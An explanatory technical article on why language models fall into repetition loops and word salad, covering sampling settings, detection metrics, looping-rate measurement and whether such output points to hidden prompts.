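# Repetition Loops and Degenerate Outputs in Large Language Models: Causes, Diagnosis and the Question of Hidden Prompts

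## How a language model writes, and where it can break down

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time, computing each piece from all the text before it. The result is usually an answer, right or wrong. Occasionally the text stops working as an answer at all, and researchers call this degenerate output.

The best-known form is the loop, in which the model keeps repeating the same span of text. Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, asked Google's Gemma 4 models for long factual lists, such as every episode of *The Wire*. The larger models sometimes settled on a fragment like "S1E6: The Detail ... no." and repeated it until they reached the length limit. A counting sequence never repeats exactly, because a number in it keeps going up. An invented example is "Try n = 41: no. Try n = 42: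 no. Try n = 43: no", continuing long after the question has been answered. Zheng, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Right On Q*, class a list as stuck if it "just counts upward without end".

Word salad is another failure, in which most of the words are real but their order carries no meaning. When a user asked ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, for a fun fact about the Golden State Warriors basketball team in February 2024, it described the players as "heroes with laugh lines that seep those dashing medleys", according to Popular Science's *ChatGPT has been generating bizarre nonsense (more than usual)* (2024). In the same week, it ended a jazz recommendation by writing "Happy listening" more than a dozen times.

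People who get an answer like this often suspect that someone has secretly changed the chatbot's settings or prompt. Some ChatGPT users guessed that OpenAI had adjusted a setting called temperature. In another case, a reader of the news site 404 Media asked the chatbot Perplexity about strategic interests in the South China Sea. The answer broke off into partly repeating text in which a "human" and an "AI" discussed the proper way to handle a sensitive question. 404 Media's *A Question About Disputed South China Sea* described this as an apparent glimpse of hidden attempts to keep the chatbot to a script.

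A loop is weak evidence of tampering. Tampering may sometimes cause one, but Lazaridis and colleagues ran the Gemma models themselves, on prompts they chose, and in the worst pairing of model and prompt, seven out of eight answers looped. Following a model through a single step of writing helps show what else can cause a loop.

### One token at a time

Software first cuts the text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and replaces each token with a number. The context is all the tokens available to the model: any instructions, the user's question, and whatever the model has already generated in reply. From the context, the model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, which usually has tens of thousands of entries or more. These scores are called logits, as Machine Learning Mastery's *The Statistics of Token Selection* explains.

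Logits are not yet probabilities. They can be negative, and they don't add up to one. The softmax formula converts them, and Raschka, who writes explanatory guides to language models, gives it in a form that includes the temperature:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Here *z*ᵢ is the logit of token *i*, *p*ᵢ is its probability, and *T* is the temperature, a positive number that the operator sets. The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential function makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to one.

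A separate procedure, the sampler, then picks a token, normally by a random draw that favors more probable tokens. The software adds that token to the context and repeats the whole computation for the next one, so a thousand-token answer takes a thousand rounds.

Suppose a chatbot has recommended an album and just written "Happy listening!" Four tokens are candidates to come next, with made-up scores. One is the end-of-answer token, which displays nothing and signals the software to stop.

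| Candidate | Logit | Probability at temperature 1 | Probability at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| end-of-answer token | 3 | 64.4% | 86.5% |
| "Enjoy" | 2 | 23.7% | 11.7% |
| "Let" | 1 | 8.7% | 1.6% |
| "Happy" | 0 | 3.2% | 0.2% |

At temperature 1, the probability in the first row is exp(3), about 20.1, divided by the total for all four tokens, about 31.2. At temperature 0.5, every logit doubles before the exponential, so the same row becomes 403.4 divided by 466.4. Halving the temperature is equivalent to squaring all the probabilities and rescaling them to add up to one, which keeps the tokens in the same order but increases the most likely token's share.

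Lowering the temperature makes the model's most likely token even more likely, whether or not that token is a good choice. In this example, that helps prevent a loop. A second "Happy" would be the first step into one, and its chance drops from about 1 in 31 at temperature 1 to 1 in 466 at the lower temperature. But every token the sampler picks goes back into the context, and, as Raschka notes, a phrase that already appears there twice can make a third copy more likely. Suppose that after a few repeats the logit for "Happy" has risen to 3 and the logit for the end-of-answer token has fallen to 0. The two rows then swap values, and the chance that the loop continues at this step is 86.5% at the lower temperature, compared with 64.4% at temperature 1.

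### The other settings

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token instead of drawing one at random. Many services use it when a user requests temperature 0, because the formula divides by the temperature and is undefined at zero. Greedy decoding has often produced repetition. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) cites the classic measurement by Holtzman and colleagues in 2020, in which 73.66% of greedy continuations ended in repetition. That figure comes from models of the GPT-2 generation and does not establish the rate for current ones.

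Two further settings shorten the list of candidates before the draw. Top-k keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring tokens. A top-k of 2 would keep only the end-of-answer token and "Enjoy", with rescaled chances of 73.1% and 26.9% at temperature 1. Top-p keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold, so the size of the group varies from step to step. A top-p of 0.8 keeps two tokens at temperature 1, because the most likely token has only 64.4%. At temperature 0.5 that token has 86.5%, so it is the only one kept.

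That last result assumes that the software applies the temperature before the cut. Chen and Wang (2026) point out in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* that software differs on this. Transformers, a widely used programming library, applies the temperature first by default. llama.cpp, a program popular with people who run models on their own computers, cuts first by default. Identical settings can therefore produce different behaviour in the two. If the cut came first in the example above, the same top-p of 0.8 would keep two tokens at either temperature, and "Enjoy" would still have a chance of about 12% at a temperature of 0.5.

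Many samplers also offer a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens or sequences that have already appeared. Developers tend to publish recommended sampling settings for their models. Chen and Wang's tests used the recommended settings, which were a temperature of 0.6, a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 20 for Alibaba's Qwen models, and a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9 for Meta's Llama. The Gemma models that looped on episode lists did so even at their default settings, with a temperature of 0.7, a top-p of 0.95, a top-k of 64 and no repetition penalty.

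### When the end-of-answer token never comes

According to the lecture notes for Columbia University's *COMS 4705*, text generation normally stops when the sampler picks the end-of-answer token or the text reaches a maximum length. The basic procedure does not check whether a paragraph has already appeared.

During a loop, the end-of-answer token may keep a small probability at every step but never be chosen. Top-p sampling can also exclude it entirely once the repeated token's probability alone reaches the threshold. Greedy decoding can make the loop permanent. If the repeated text has filled the context window, the same contexts recur and lead to the same choices, so the output ends only at the length limit.

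Developers can see why an answer stopped. LlamaIndex, a company that sells document-processing tools, notes that OpenAI's programming interface typically labels a looping answer with the finish reason "length". The label is a useful hint, but a sound answer that reaches the length limit gets it too. Someone using an ordinary chat page may see only that the text keeps coming. Arena, a website for comparing models, attributes such answers to a known bug and advises users to press the stop button.

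The model may also produce the correct end-of-answer token while the software running it is set to stop at a different one. Generation then continues past the end of the answer, and the text that follows can look very odd.

### Where the scores come from

The logits depend on the context and on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Most of that adjustment happens in pretraining, which uses an enormous body of text and raises the probability of the token that actually came next. During pretraining, the model predicts each token from the real preceding text, but when it generates, it relies on its own earlier output, including any mistakes. One weak choice can create a context unlike anything in its training, which makes the next choice less reliable. Researchers call this mismatch between training and generation "exposure bias", and Zheng and colleagues treat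 it as a main reason why long answers from compressed models go wrong.

A pretrained model continues documents, which is not the same as answering questions. Instruction tuning trains it further on requests paired with good responses, which also gives it many examples of answers that stop when they are complete.

Reasoning training comes later still and teaches models to write out a long chain of working before they answer. Developers do this partly by reinforcement learning, which makes working more probable if it led to a good result, and partly by distillation, in which a smaller "student" model trains on text from a larger "teacher". In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) describe how looping became less severe as models grew and instruction data improved, then came back with reasoning models. They suggest that the training text encourages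 looping because it is full of backtracking and rechecking.

Even after this training, a chat model receives a conversation as one long sequence of tokens. A chat template produces this sequence, adding special tokens to mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. The sequence often opens with a system prompt, instructions that the provider or developer places before the user's message and that the user usually can't see. These instructions are tokens in the context, and they influence the logits through the same computation as all the other tokens.

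The effects of a faulty template can easily be mistaken for tampering. Raschka warns that a missing marker at the start of the model's turn, or a wrong end-of-turn token, can make a model write both sides of a conversation indefinitely. In the Perplexity case, the dialogue between a "human" and an "AI" might be leaked instructions, as 404 Media supposed, but a model that had run past the end of its turn could also write a dialogue, and the text alone is not enough to tell which happened.

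### Five places to look

A degenerate output can come from the sampler, whose settings may start a loop or keep it going. It can also come from the trained weights, which may give a repeated phrase a high score under ordinary conditions. Researchers have not settled why the weights do this. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) distinguishes explanations based on repetition in the training text from those based on copying mechanisms inside the trained network.

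Users who suspect a hidden prompt are worried about changes to the context. An edited system prompt, inserted text or deleted history would all count as hidden changes. A broken template would too, though it is a more mundane fault. A visible prompt can also cause problems, for instance if it ends in an unfinished list that the model may continue with similar items.

Output can also break down because of the serving system, the programs and hardware that run the model and return its tokens. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) traces the nonsense ChatGPT produced in February 2024 to an update with a bug in the step that picks the numbers standing for tokens. Low-level routines had returned incorrect results on certain configurations of graphics chips. The users who suspected the temperature setting were close to the right step, but the fault was in the calculation.

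Finally, someone may have altered the model after its release, often to make it cheaper to run. Zheng and colleagues crudely rounded the weights of three Qwen3 models to two bits each, which leaves four possible levels per weight within a group. Averaged over nine benchmarks, between 98.8% and almost 100% of answers then ran to the length limit. After careful recovery training, the share was between 3.9% and 5.5%. Models can also loop after pruning, which deletes some of their weights. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026), a study of pruned models, uses as its motivating example an output that repeats the sentence "The cemetery is designed to be a peaceful place" without variation.

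The best order for testing these depends on what the person investigating can access. Raschka writes for programmers who run a model with their own code, and he has them verify the template, the token log and the stopping rules before they change the sampling settings. That makes sense for people who can inspect the code. Someone who has only the strange answer and a hosted model is better off starting with the sampler, if the service exposes its settings, because changing one number and asking again is quick and helps narrow down the cause. If the model loops under greedy decoding but usually doesn't at a moderate temperature, the sampling settings are probably part of the problem. If many prompts loop under every setting, it makes sense to look more closely at the weights or the template.

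The trained weights come next because they supply the baseline. The test for a hidden prompt has to follow, since one can't say that a particular loop needs a secret cause without knowing how often an unaltered model loops on an ordinary prompt. Checking the serving software takes more work because it means running the same model on the same context elsewhere or relying on the provider's account. Alteration of the model comes last because it can produce the same symptoms as any of the other faults, and a convincing test needs the original model for comparison.

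## Naming the failure and measuring how often it happens

Before comparing a strange answer with a baseline, an investigator needs to name the type of failure and measure how often it occurs. Naming the type matters because the usual detectors look for exact repetition, and several types of failure contain little or none.

### Seven kinds of breakdown

In a single-token run, the sampler picks the same token over and over. In *One Byte, One Token*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) retrained Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B to read and write text one byte at a time. Some answers from their early versions ended in an unbroken run of line breaks. On a chat page, this would look like blank space after the answer, and a user might not recognize it as repetition.

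A verbatim phrase loop repeats several tokens exactly. Lazaridis and colleagues call this a "tight loop", and their lists of episodes of *The Wire* contain many. Pipis and colleagues noticed that Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models often found and presented the answer, then got stuck in phrase loops, repeating lines such as "We'll produce answer in plain text."

List collapse, which Lazaridis and colleagues call a "soft loop", is easier to overlook. They asked the smallest Gemma 4 model for the 88 modern constellations in alphabetical order. The first 47 entries were mostly correct, and entries 48 to 88 all read "Volans". The numbering stayed correct and Volans is a real constellation, so no line looks wrong on its own.

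A counting sequence differs from a loop of digits because it keeps changing. *Word Salad Chopper* (Xie, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) shows a model working through a mathematics problem case by case ("For k=1", and later k=12, k=14 and k=27) without reaching a conclusion. The paper's software cut it off at the 318th paragraph. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) calls a loop of digits a "numerical loop" and counts one when a repeating block of digits runs past 500 tokens, because none of the paper's problems needs more than 500 digits. The threshold has to come from the task because the digits alone can't show that a model is stuck. Dividing 1 by 7, for example, correctly gives 142857 repeating forever.

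A model can also repeat the same reasoning in different words. In one trace from Pipis and colleagues, a small model had to sort pairs of letters into two-letter words. It kept re-deriving, in slightly different sentences, that each pair is in alphabetical order, and eventually began repeating the same text exactly. In the cases Duan and colleagues analyzed, repetition of meaning also came before repetition of text.

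Word salad has no such pattern. After Zhang and colleagues retrained their byte model only on Chinese and English, its translations into languages such as Greek, Thai and Hebrew looped or turned into word salad. Xie and colleagues use "word salad" differently, to mean useless self-repetition, including endless enumeration. Most of what they measured would count here as loops, reworded reasoning or counting sequences.

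Finally, an answer can contain characters from the wrong script, such as a Korean sentence that switches to Thai letters halfway through. In a milder form, one symbol replaces another, as when the byte model occasionally produced a geometric shape instead of a multiplication sign.

One answer can pass through several of these. It helps to record how the trouble started as well as how it ended, since the start is closer to the cause.

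### What the detectors count

Most detectors work with n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive tokens. If each word is a token, "the cat saw the cat" has four 2-grams, two of which are "the cat".

Pipis and colleagues count a response as looping if any 30-gram appears in it at least 20 times. The copies don't have to be adjacent. If a loop repeats a span of *L* tokens, the same 30-gram recurs every *L* tokens, so the response meets the threshold after 30 + 19*L* tokens of looping. That is 49 tokens for a single repeated token, 220 for a ten-token phrase and 1,930 for a 100-token paragraph. For models without reasoning training, which write shorter answers, they required only 10 copies.

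Chen and Wang's rule requires a span of at least 4 tokens to occur at least 5 times in a row, with the copies covering at least 60 tokens in total. A 4-token span therefore needs 15 copies, while a 100-token paragraph needs 5. Their program searches for spans of up to 400 tokens, so it would miss a longer repeating block.

Lazaridis and colleagues define each of their types with a separate rule. A tight loop is a span of 5 to 40 tokens that repeats verbatim at least three times at the end of the output. A list collapse is at least four consecutive lines that are identical after the program removes list markers and ignores capitalization and spacing.

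Unlike the yes-or-no rules above, the share of repeated n-grams measures how much of an answer is repeated. It is commonly defined as 1 minus the ratio of distinct n-grams to total n-grams. Suppose the first half of a 1,000-token answer has no repetition and the second half is a ten-token loop. The answer contains 993 8-grams, of which 510 are distinct, so the share is 1 − 510/993, or about 49%. When Zhang and colleagues sorted answers for further training, they required clean answers to have a repetition rate of 3% or less, among other conditions, and classified any answer with a rate of 10% or more as bad.

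Compression works without tokens. *The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (2026) defines the compression ratio as

*R*(*x*) = *C*(*x*) / |*x*|

where |*x*| is the size of the text in bytes and *C*(*x*) is its size after compression with gzip, a standard program. Gzip replaces a passage that has appeared recently with a short pointer back to it. A loop therefore takes up very little space, and the ratio keeps falling as the loop continues. For ordinary text, *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) reports average ratios of 0.541 for human writing and 0.587 for machine writing. Short texts compress less well than long ones, so the fair comparison is with normal answers of similar length.

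Applying these definitions to each kind of breakdown gives the following results, assuming that the trouble fills most of a long output.

| Kind of output | 30-gram, 20 times | Span, 5 times in a row | Lazaridis and colleagues | Repeated 8-grams | Low compression ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-token run | found | found | found | found | found |
| Phrase loop | found | found | found up to 40 tokens | found | found |
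| List collapse, short entries | missed | missed | found | missed | found |
| Counting sequence, short items | missed | missed | usually missed | missed | found |
| Reworded reasoning | missed | missed | missed | sometimes found | sometimes found |
| Word salad | missed | missed | missed | missed | missed |
| Wrong script | missed | missed | missed | missed | missed |

The counting sequence "Try n = 41: no. Try n = 42: no." shows why exact matching fails. If each item is eight tokens long and one of those tokens is the number, every 8-gram contains a number. No number recurs, so the share of repeated 8-grams stays at zero however long the sequence runs. About half of the 4-grams contain no number and therefore repeat, so the share of repeated 4-grams approaches 50%.

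An easy fix is to replace every number with the same placeholder before running the detector. This turns a counting sequence into an ordinary phrase loop, but it can also make a legitimate table of years and totals look like one.

Detecting reasoning that repeats in different words requires some measure of meaning. Xie and colleagues split the text at blank lines and use a small model to convert each paragraph into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They flag a paragraph if its similarity to an earlier one reaches 0.99. With such a high threshold, they can catch repeats with small changes of wording but will probably miss real paraphrases. Duan and colleagues instead sort sentences into 200 groups according to the model's internal activity and look for a repeating cycle of groups. This can reveal circular reasoning before the text repeats, but it requires running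 the model and reading its internal activity.

This gap affects a large share of failures. In one test of an early byte model, 34 of 198 answers (17%) filled the entire output limit without giving an answer. Zhang and colleagues describe about half of such runaway outputs as exact loops. In the other half, the model kept revising its reasoning, with a repetition rate near zero. A repetition detector would have missed those, so someone relying on it might have reported only half of the failures.

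A program can detect characters from the wrong script by counting the letters in each script. Zhang and colleagues did this in a small test of 22 languages. They counted a language as kept if at least 90% of the letters in both a translation and an answer were in the right script and neither text looped. Without a reasoning phase, the original model kept 21 languages and the byte model kept 11. The check can't detect word salad in the right script, and it would wrongly reject a language lesson that mixes two scripts on purpose.

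Word salad is the hardest failure to detect automatically. One candidate is perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* used the old GPT-2 model and measured average perplexities of 40.0 for human text and 30.2 for machine text. Word salad should score much higher, but so might a list of part numbers or a text in a language that GPT-2 handles poorly. Reading the answers is the better test when only a handful are suspicious.

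### Correct answers that look like loops

Some users ask for repetition, so it's necessary to read the request before calling an output a loop. Chen and Wang gave models twelve tasks that require repetition, including copying a sentence five or eight times, writing a four-line chorus after each of four verses, and putting a fixed line in every item of a list. A correct answer to the copying task meets their definition of a loop if the sentence is at least 12 tokens long. The chorus doesn't meet that definition because verses separate the copies, but it does raise the share of repeated n-grams.

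Tables and lists cause similar problems. Bayern Munich won the German football championship every year from 2013 to 2023, so a correct numbered list of champions without the years would contain eleven identical entries, well over the four that the list-collapse rule requires.

Mathematical writing can repeat an expression many times without being stuck in a loop. Pipis and colleagues tried a looser rule that counted a response as looping if any 10-gram appeared at least 10 times. They read responses that this rule flagged and the 30-gram rule didn't, and nearly all were false positives, such as a derivation that kept reusing the expression (33/(2√14))*y*.

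Lazaridis and colleagues checked their detector against people who did not know its results. The reviewers' first judgments agreed on 69 of 81 outputs, and a third judgment settled the other 12. The reviewers ultimately found repetition in 44 outputs. The detector caught 36 of these and wrongly flagged 5 others. In four of the false alarms, the program had stripped lines down to nothing and then treated the empty lines as identical list entries. The fifth was a long run of separator characters, which the reviewers considered a different kind of breakdown. All eight misses contained long repeated blocks that either exceeded 40 tokens or changed slightly each time.

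That is respectable accuracy, but the researchers chose the sample partly based on what the detector had found, so the figures don't show its error rate on ordinary answers. The reviewers also initially disagreed on 15% of the outputs, which suggests that the boundary is unclear even to careful readers.

### How far the definition moves the rate

The looping rate is the share of sampled answers that contain a loop under a stated definition, without which the number means very little. Zhang and colleagues found a repeated 8-gram in 46% of the byte model's answers. Under a stricter criterion, which counted loops and repetition of whole sentences, the rate was only 4 to 6%. They warn that the two figures are not directly comparable. The 46% can still be compared with the rates of other models measured the same way on the same prompts, which were 6% for a commercial model and 13% for another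 open model. But it would be wrong to tell users that nearly half of the answers got stuck.

Other measurements move in the same way:

| Outputs | Looser definition | Stricter definition |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, competition mathematics, greedy decoding (Pipis and colleagues) | 49% (10-gram, 10 times) | 4% (30-gram, 20 times) |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B, same test (Pipis and colleagues) | 84% (10-gram, 10 times) | 30% (30-gram, 20 times) |
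| 1,780 answers with default samplers (Chen and Wang) | 17% (3 copies, 30 tokens) | 9% (10 copies, 150 tokens) |

Small changes to a strict definition affect the results less. When Pipis and colleagues required a 20-gram or a 40-gram instead of a 30-gram, rates moved by at most four percentage points and the ranking of the models stayed the same. It is therefore fairly safe to compare models measured with the same strict rule, but usually not to compare rates from different papers.

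Two reasonable detectors can produce very different counts. Lazaridis and colleagues ran their own detector and the one from Liquid AI's Antidoom tool on the same 400 answers from Qwen3.5-4B. Antidoom's detector flagged 181 answers and theirs flagged 74. Yet Antidoom's had been the more conservative one in the comparison with human reviewers, where it caught 26 of the 44 repetitive outputs with one false alarm. No one labeled the 400 Qwen answers by hand, so it isn't clear which count is closer to the truth.

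Token size also matters. The original Qwen3.8 tokens average 4.35 bytes in English, so a 30-gram covers about 130 bytes, or perhaps 20 words. In the converted byte model, 30 tokens cover only five or six words. Applying the 30-gram rule unchanged would make the byte model look worse because the rule would flag much shorter repeats. Running the detector on characters or words instead of tokens avoids this.

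The measured rate also depends on the choice of prompts. Duan and colleagues built LoopBench, a set of 700 problems meant to provoke loops, such as long divisions and logic puzzles. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 looped on 62% of LoopBench, compared with 6.7% on a 2025 mathematics competition, so neither figure is the model's general looping rate.

A low looping rate does not prove that the answers are good, either. Lazaridis and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B with Liquid AI's anti-loop procedure, and afterwards both detectors flagged none of the 400 answers. Yet on the 181 prompts where Antidoom's detector had previously found a loop, 113 answers still ran to the token limit. Zhang and colleagues used further training to cut the share of bad samples from 11.9% to 0.2%, but mostly because the model had nearly stopped reasoning. In 211 of the 252 answers with a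 reasoning phase, that phase was shorter than 60 characters. A looping rate should therefore be reported with the share of answers that finished and the share that were correct.

### How many samples are enough

Zhang and colleagues gave the unconverted Qwen3.8-27B a long task in Chinese, and it repeated itself in 2 of 10 samples. When they drew three samples, it didn't repeat itself in any, which is compatible with the first result.

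If each sample has an independent chance *p* of looping, the chance of seeing no loop in *n* samples is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a looping rate of 20%, three samples all come out clean with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, or 51% of the time. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one loop, (1 − *p*)ⁿ must be no more than 0.05, which gives

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

At a 20% rate the right-hand side is 13.4, so 14 samples are necessary. At 1% it is 298.1, so the number is 299.

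| True looping rate | Chance that 3 samples show no loop | Chance that 10 samples show no loop | Samples for a 95% chance of at least one loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 20% | 51% | 11% | 14 |
| 10% | 73% | 35% | 29 |
| 5% | 86% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 97% | 90% | 299 |

Zhang and colleagues recommend taking at least 10 samples and reporting how often the failure occurred. Ten is a sensible minimum for a common failure, but so few samples can easily miss a rare one. They also give only a rough rate. If 2 of 10 samples loop, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 3% to 56%.

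Showing that a change helped takes many more samples than finding a loop. After one round of training, Zhang and colleagues saw repetition on a set of English inputs fall from 2 in 10 samples to 1 in 10. If the true rate had stayed at 20%, there would still be a 38% chance of seeing at most one loop in 10 samples, so the drop is hardly evidence of improvement. Distinguishing a 20% rate from a 10% rate takes roughly 200 samples for each setting, with the usual 5% significance level and 80% chance of detecting the difference.

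These calculations assume independent samples, which is often false. Greedy decoding normally gives the same or nearly the same answer each time. Pipis and colleagues ran five greedy continuations from one starting point and got only two distinct texts. Ten greedy runs of one prompt may therefore give little more information than one, so varying the prompt is more useful.

Loops also cluster on particular prompts. In a test by Lazaridis and colleagues with six new prompts, the unedited Gemma models looped in 46 of 384 answers. All 46 came from four prompts that were rewordings of known triggers, while the other two prompts produced no loops in 128 answers. A hundred samples of one prompt can give a good estimate of how often it causes loops, but almost no information about other prompts.

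When a single bad answer prompts an investigation, including it in the count inflates the failure rate, because it was selected for being strange. The count should begin with the first new sample.

### What to record before testing a cause

A retry is only a fair test if it repeats the original conditions, and details are easiest to collect before anyone changes a setting. The record should contain:

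- The full context, including earlier messages, attached documents and the system prompt if it is visible. The Chinese task that caused repetition in Qwen3.8 had 24,000 to 32,000 tokens of preceding text, so pasting only the last question into a new chat would have been a different test.
- The exact model version, because a provider can put a new version behind the same product name.
- The sampler settings, any fixed random seed, and whether the reasoning mode was on. With reasoning on, the largest Gemma 4 model looped in five of eight attempts to list the episodes of *The Wire*. With it off, none of the eight looped.
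- The time and time zone, which make it possible to compare the failure with a provider's later incident report.
- The endpoint, meaning the web page, app or programming address that received the request, along with the serving software if known. Lazaridis and colleagues had two answers that looped in one program and did not loop when they ran the model again through another.
- The token limit and the finish reason. Lazaridis and colleagues first stopped answers at 1,536 tokens. With limits of 4,000 to 8,000, their two larger models often spent the extra space correcting themselves without settling on an answer.

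The raw output belongs in the record too, preferably from a request that returns the whole answer at once. Some of the stuttering that Zhang and colleagues saw on screen came from software that sent pieces of text twice while displaying the answer live. The complete output of the same request did not contain the repeated text.

Someone using an ordinary chat page won't have access to most of these fields. They can still save the whole conversation, the displayed model name, the time, and any custom instructions or memory that the service may have added to the context. It's best to save these before asking for a new answer.

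## Testing whether the sampling settings keep the loop going

Once the record is complete, the sampling settings are usually the easiest potential cause to test. The basic test is to run the same model on the same context with different settings and see whether it loops less. Interpreting the result requires some knowledge of how settings start and sustain loops, and how the usual remedies affect the rest of the text.

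### Why the likeliest text repeats

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) found that the text a model rates as most probable is often repetitive in open-ended writing. They gave GPT-2 Large, a model with 762 million parameters, the openings of web documents and generated 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens with each sampling method. They counted a continuation as repetitive if it ended in at least three copies of the same phrase. With greedy decoding, 73.66% of the continuations were repetitive.

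| Source of the text | Ends in repetition | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.5 |
| Top-k 40, temperature 0.7 | 8.86% | 3.5 |
| Top-k 40, temperature 1 | 0.78% | 6.9 |
| Top-p 0.95 | 0.36% | 13.1 |
| Pure sampling | 0.22% | 22.7 |
| Human writers | 0.28% | 12.4 |

Pure sampling here means drawing from the whole vocabulary at temperature 1. Greedy text was far more predictable to GPT-2 than human text was, as its low perplexity shows. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that people avoid stating the obvious, so good writing includes words that a reader could not have guessed. If so, always picking the most likely word won't produce human-like text, even with a much larger model.

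Pure sampling rarely repeated itself, but its text often made little sense. Each unlikely token has a tiny chance of being picked, but there are tens of thousands of them, so the model sometimes picks one, which makes its next prediction worse. One continuation about stranded whales included the phrase "white-bat and umidauda migration". The paper introduced top-p sampling to prevent this kind of near-nonsense by cutting off the unlikely tokens, but the method also has a side effect on loops that have already started.

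### Each copy makes the next one more likely

Holtzman and colleagues also noticed that a phrase usually becomes more probable each time it appears, even if its words are random. *Learning to Break the Loop*, by Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), measured this effect in detail. The effect was puzzling because models learn from human text, where such repetition is rare. In Wikitext-103, a collection of more than 100 million words from Wikipedia, only 0.02% of sentences repeat the one before.

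Researchers trained a model with 750 million parameters on Wikitext-103. Then they took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books, and 1,000 strings of random tokens, repeated each one 100 times, and fed the result to the model. They recorded the probability the model gave to every token in every copy. Because the researchers supplied all the text, no sampler was involved, and the probabilities depended only on the model's weights and the context.

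Xu and colleagues tracked the average probability of the tokens in each copy, the share of tokens that were more probable than in the first copy, and the share that were both more probable and ranked first, which greedy decoding would pick. By the second copy, more than 90% of tokens had become more probable. In "I love oranges. I love oranges", for example, the model would typically give the second "oranges" a higher probability than the first. All three measures rose with further copies and then leveled off.

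The probability of a repeated sentence rose faster and higher when the sentence was more probable to begin with. Greedy decoding tends to produce such sentences, which helps explain why it loops so often. The first copy makes a second more likely, and by the third or fourth, the next token in the repeated sentence may have no close competitor.

Their remedy, called DITTO, is extra training on deliberately repetitive text. The software picks a sentence from the training data and repeats it until the input is full. For each token in the copies, training then minimizes

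−log(1 − |*p*ₙ − *λp*ₙ₋₁|)

where *p*ₙ is the token's probability in copy *n* and *p*ₙ₋₁ is its probability in the previous copy, which the training step treats as fixed. The loss is smallest when *p*ₙ equals *λ* times *p*ₙ₋₁. With *λ* set to 0.5, a token that had a probability of 0.8 in one copy should have 0.4 in the next and 0.2 in the one after that. Xu and colleagues mixed this training equally with ordinary training for 10,000 steps.

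Under greedy decoding, the share of duplicate sentences fell from 14.5% to 2.85%, compared with 0.01% in human text. The model also became slightly better at predicting real text, with perplexity falling from 25.7 to 24.3. Human judges preferred its greedy output to the original model's in 84% of comparisons. Unlikelihood training, an older method that directly lowers the probability of repeated tokens, cut the share of duplicate sentences to 0.05% in one version. But its continuations were often irrelevant to the opening text, and a repeated sentence still became more probable with each copy.

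Changing the sampler reduced repetition even more than DITTO did. In the original model, 44.2% of 4-grams were duplicates under greedy decoding and 1.4% under top-p 0.9, close to the 1.1% in human text. Random sampling avoids the most likely sentences and sometimes breaks a repetition before it becomes established. For models like these, replacing greedy decoding with top-p sampling would have eliminated most of the repetition. Current models can still loop under top-p, though, and Chen and Wang explain why it is often hard for them to stop.

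### When a loop can no longer end

Chen and Wang leave aside how loops start and ask what the chance is that one continues. While a loop lasts, its text is completely predictable, so the probability of each next token under given settings is a fixed number that software can compute. Multiplying these numbers over one copy of the repeated text gives *Q*, the chance that the model completes that copy. The chance that the loop lasts at least *m* more copies is

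*Q*₁ × *Q*₂ × … × *Q*ₘ

If *Q* stays at 0.99, the chance of 100 more copies is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. At 0.999 it is 90%. For the same probability per token, *Q* is lower when the repeated text is longer. If every token in a 20-token sentence has a probability of 0.999, *Q* is only about 0.98, and the chance of 100 more copies is 14%.

Cutting the candidate list can raise *Q* to exactly 1. Under top-p 0.9, once the loop's next token has a probability of 0.9, the sampler always picks it and discards every other token, even though the model may still assign a 10% chance to leaving the loop. Chen and Wang call such a position locked. If every position in the repeated text stays locked, the loop can end only at the length limit.

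Greedy decoding locks a position as soon as the loop token ranks first. Min-p drops any token whose probability is below a chosen fraction of the top token's. With that fraction at 0.1, a position locks when the loop token is more than ten times as probable as the next most probable token. Pure sampling never locks a position, because every token keeps some chance of being selected.

To see how often this happens, Chen and Wang repeated sentences from English and Chinese Wikipedia, along with hand-written dialogue, list items and code, up to 200 times. They fed these texts to eleven open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and computed what each sampler would do. Under top-p 0.9, 71% to 100% of the texts, depending on the model, were locked at every position through the last ten copies, compared with none under pure sampling. The lock often formed early, with half of the sentences locked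 after 5 to 71 copies, depending on the model. Because the researchers wrote the repetitions themselves, these figures measure how hard it is to leave a loop, not how often a model enters one.

Lowering the temperature can make locking easier, but only in software that applies temperature before top-p. With a temperature of 0.7 applied before a top-p of 0.9, a token with an original probability of 0.823 is enough to lock a position.

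A loop can also reach the length limit without a lock. Chen and Wang asked two models for structured output, such as tables and logs. They counted how many of the 360 answers at each setting looped until they reached a 3,000-token limit.

| Sampler | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' recommended settings | 59 | 54 |
| Temperature 0.6, no cut | 53 | 40 |
| Temperature 1, no cut | 24 | 0 |

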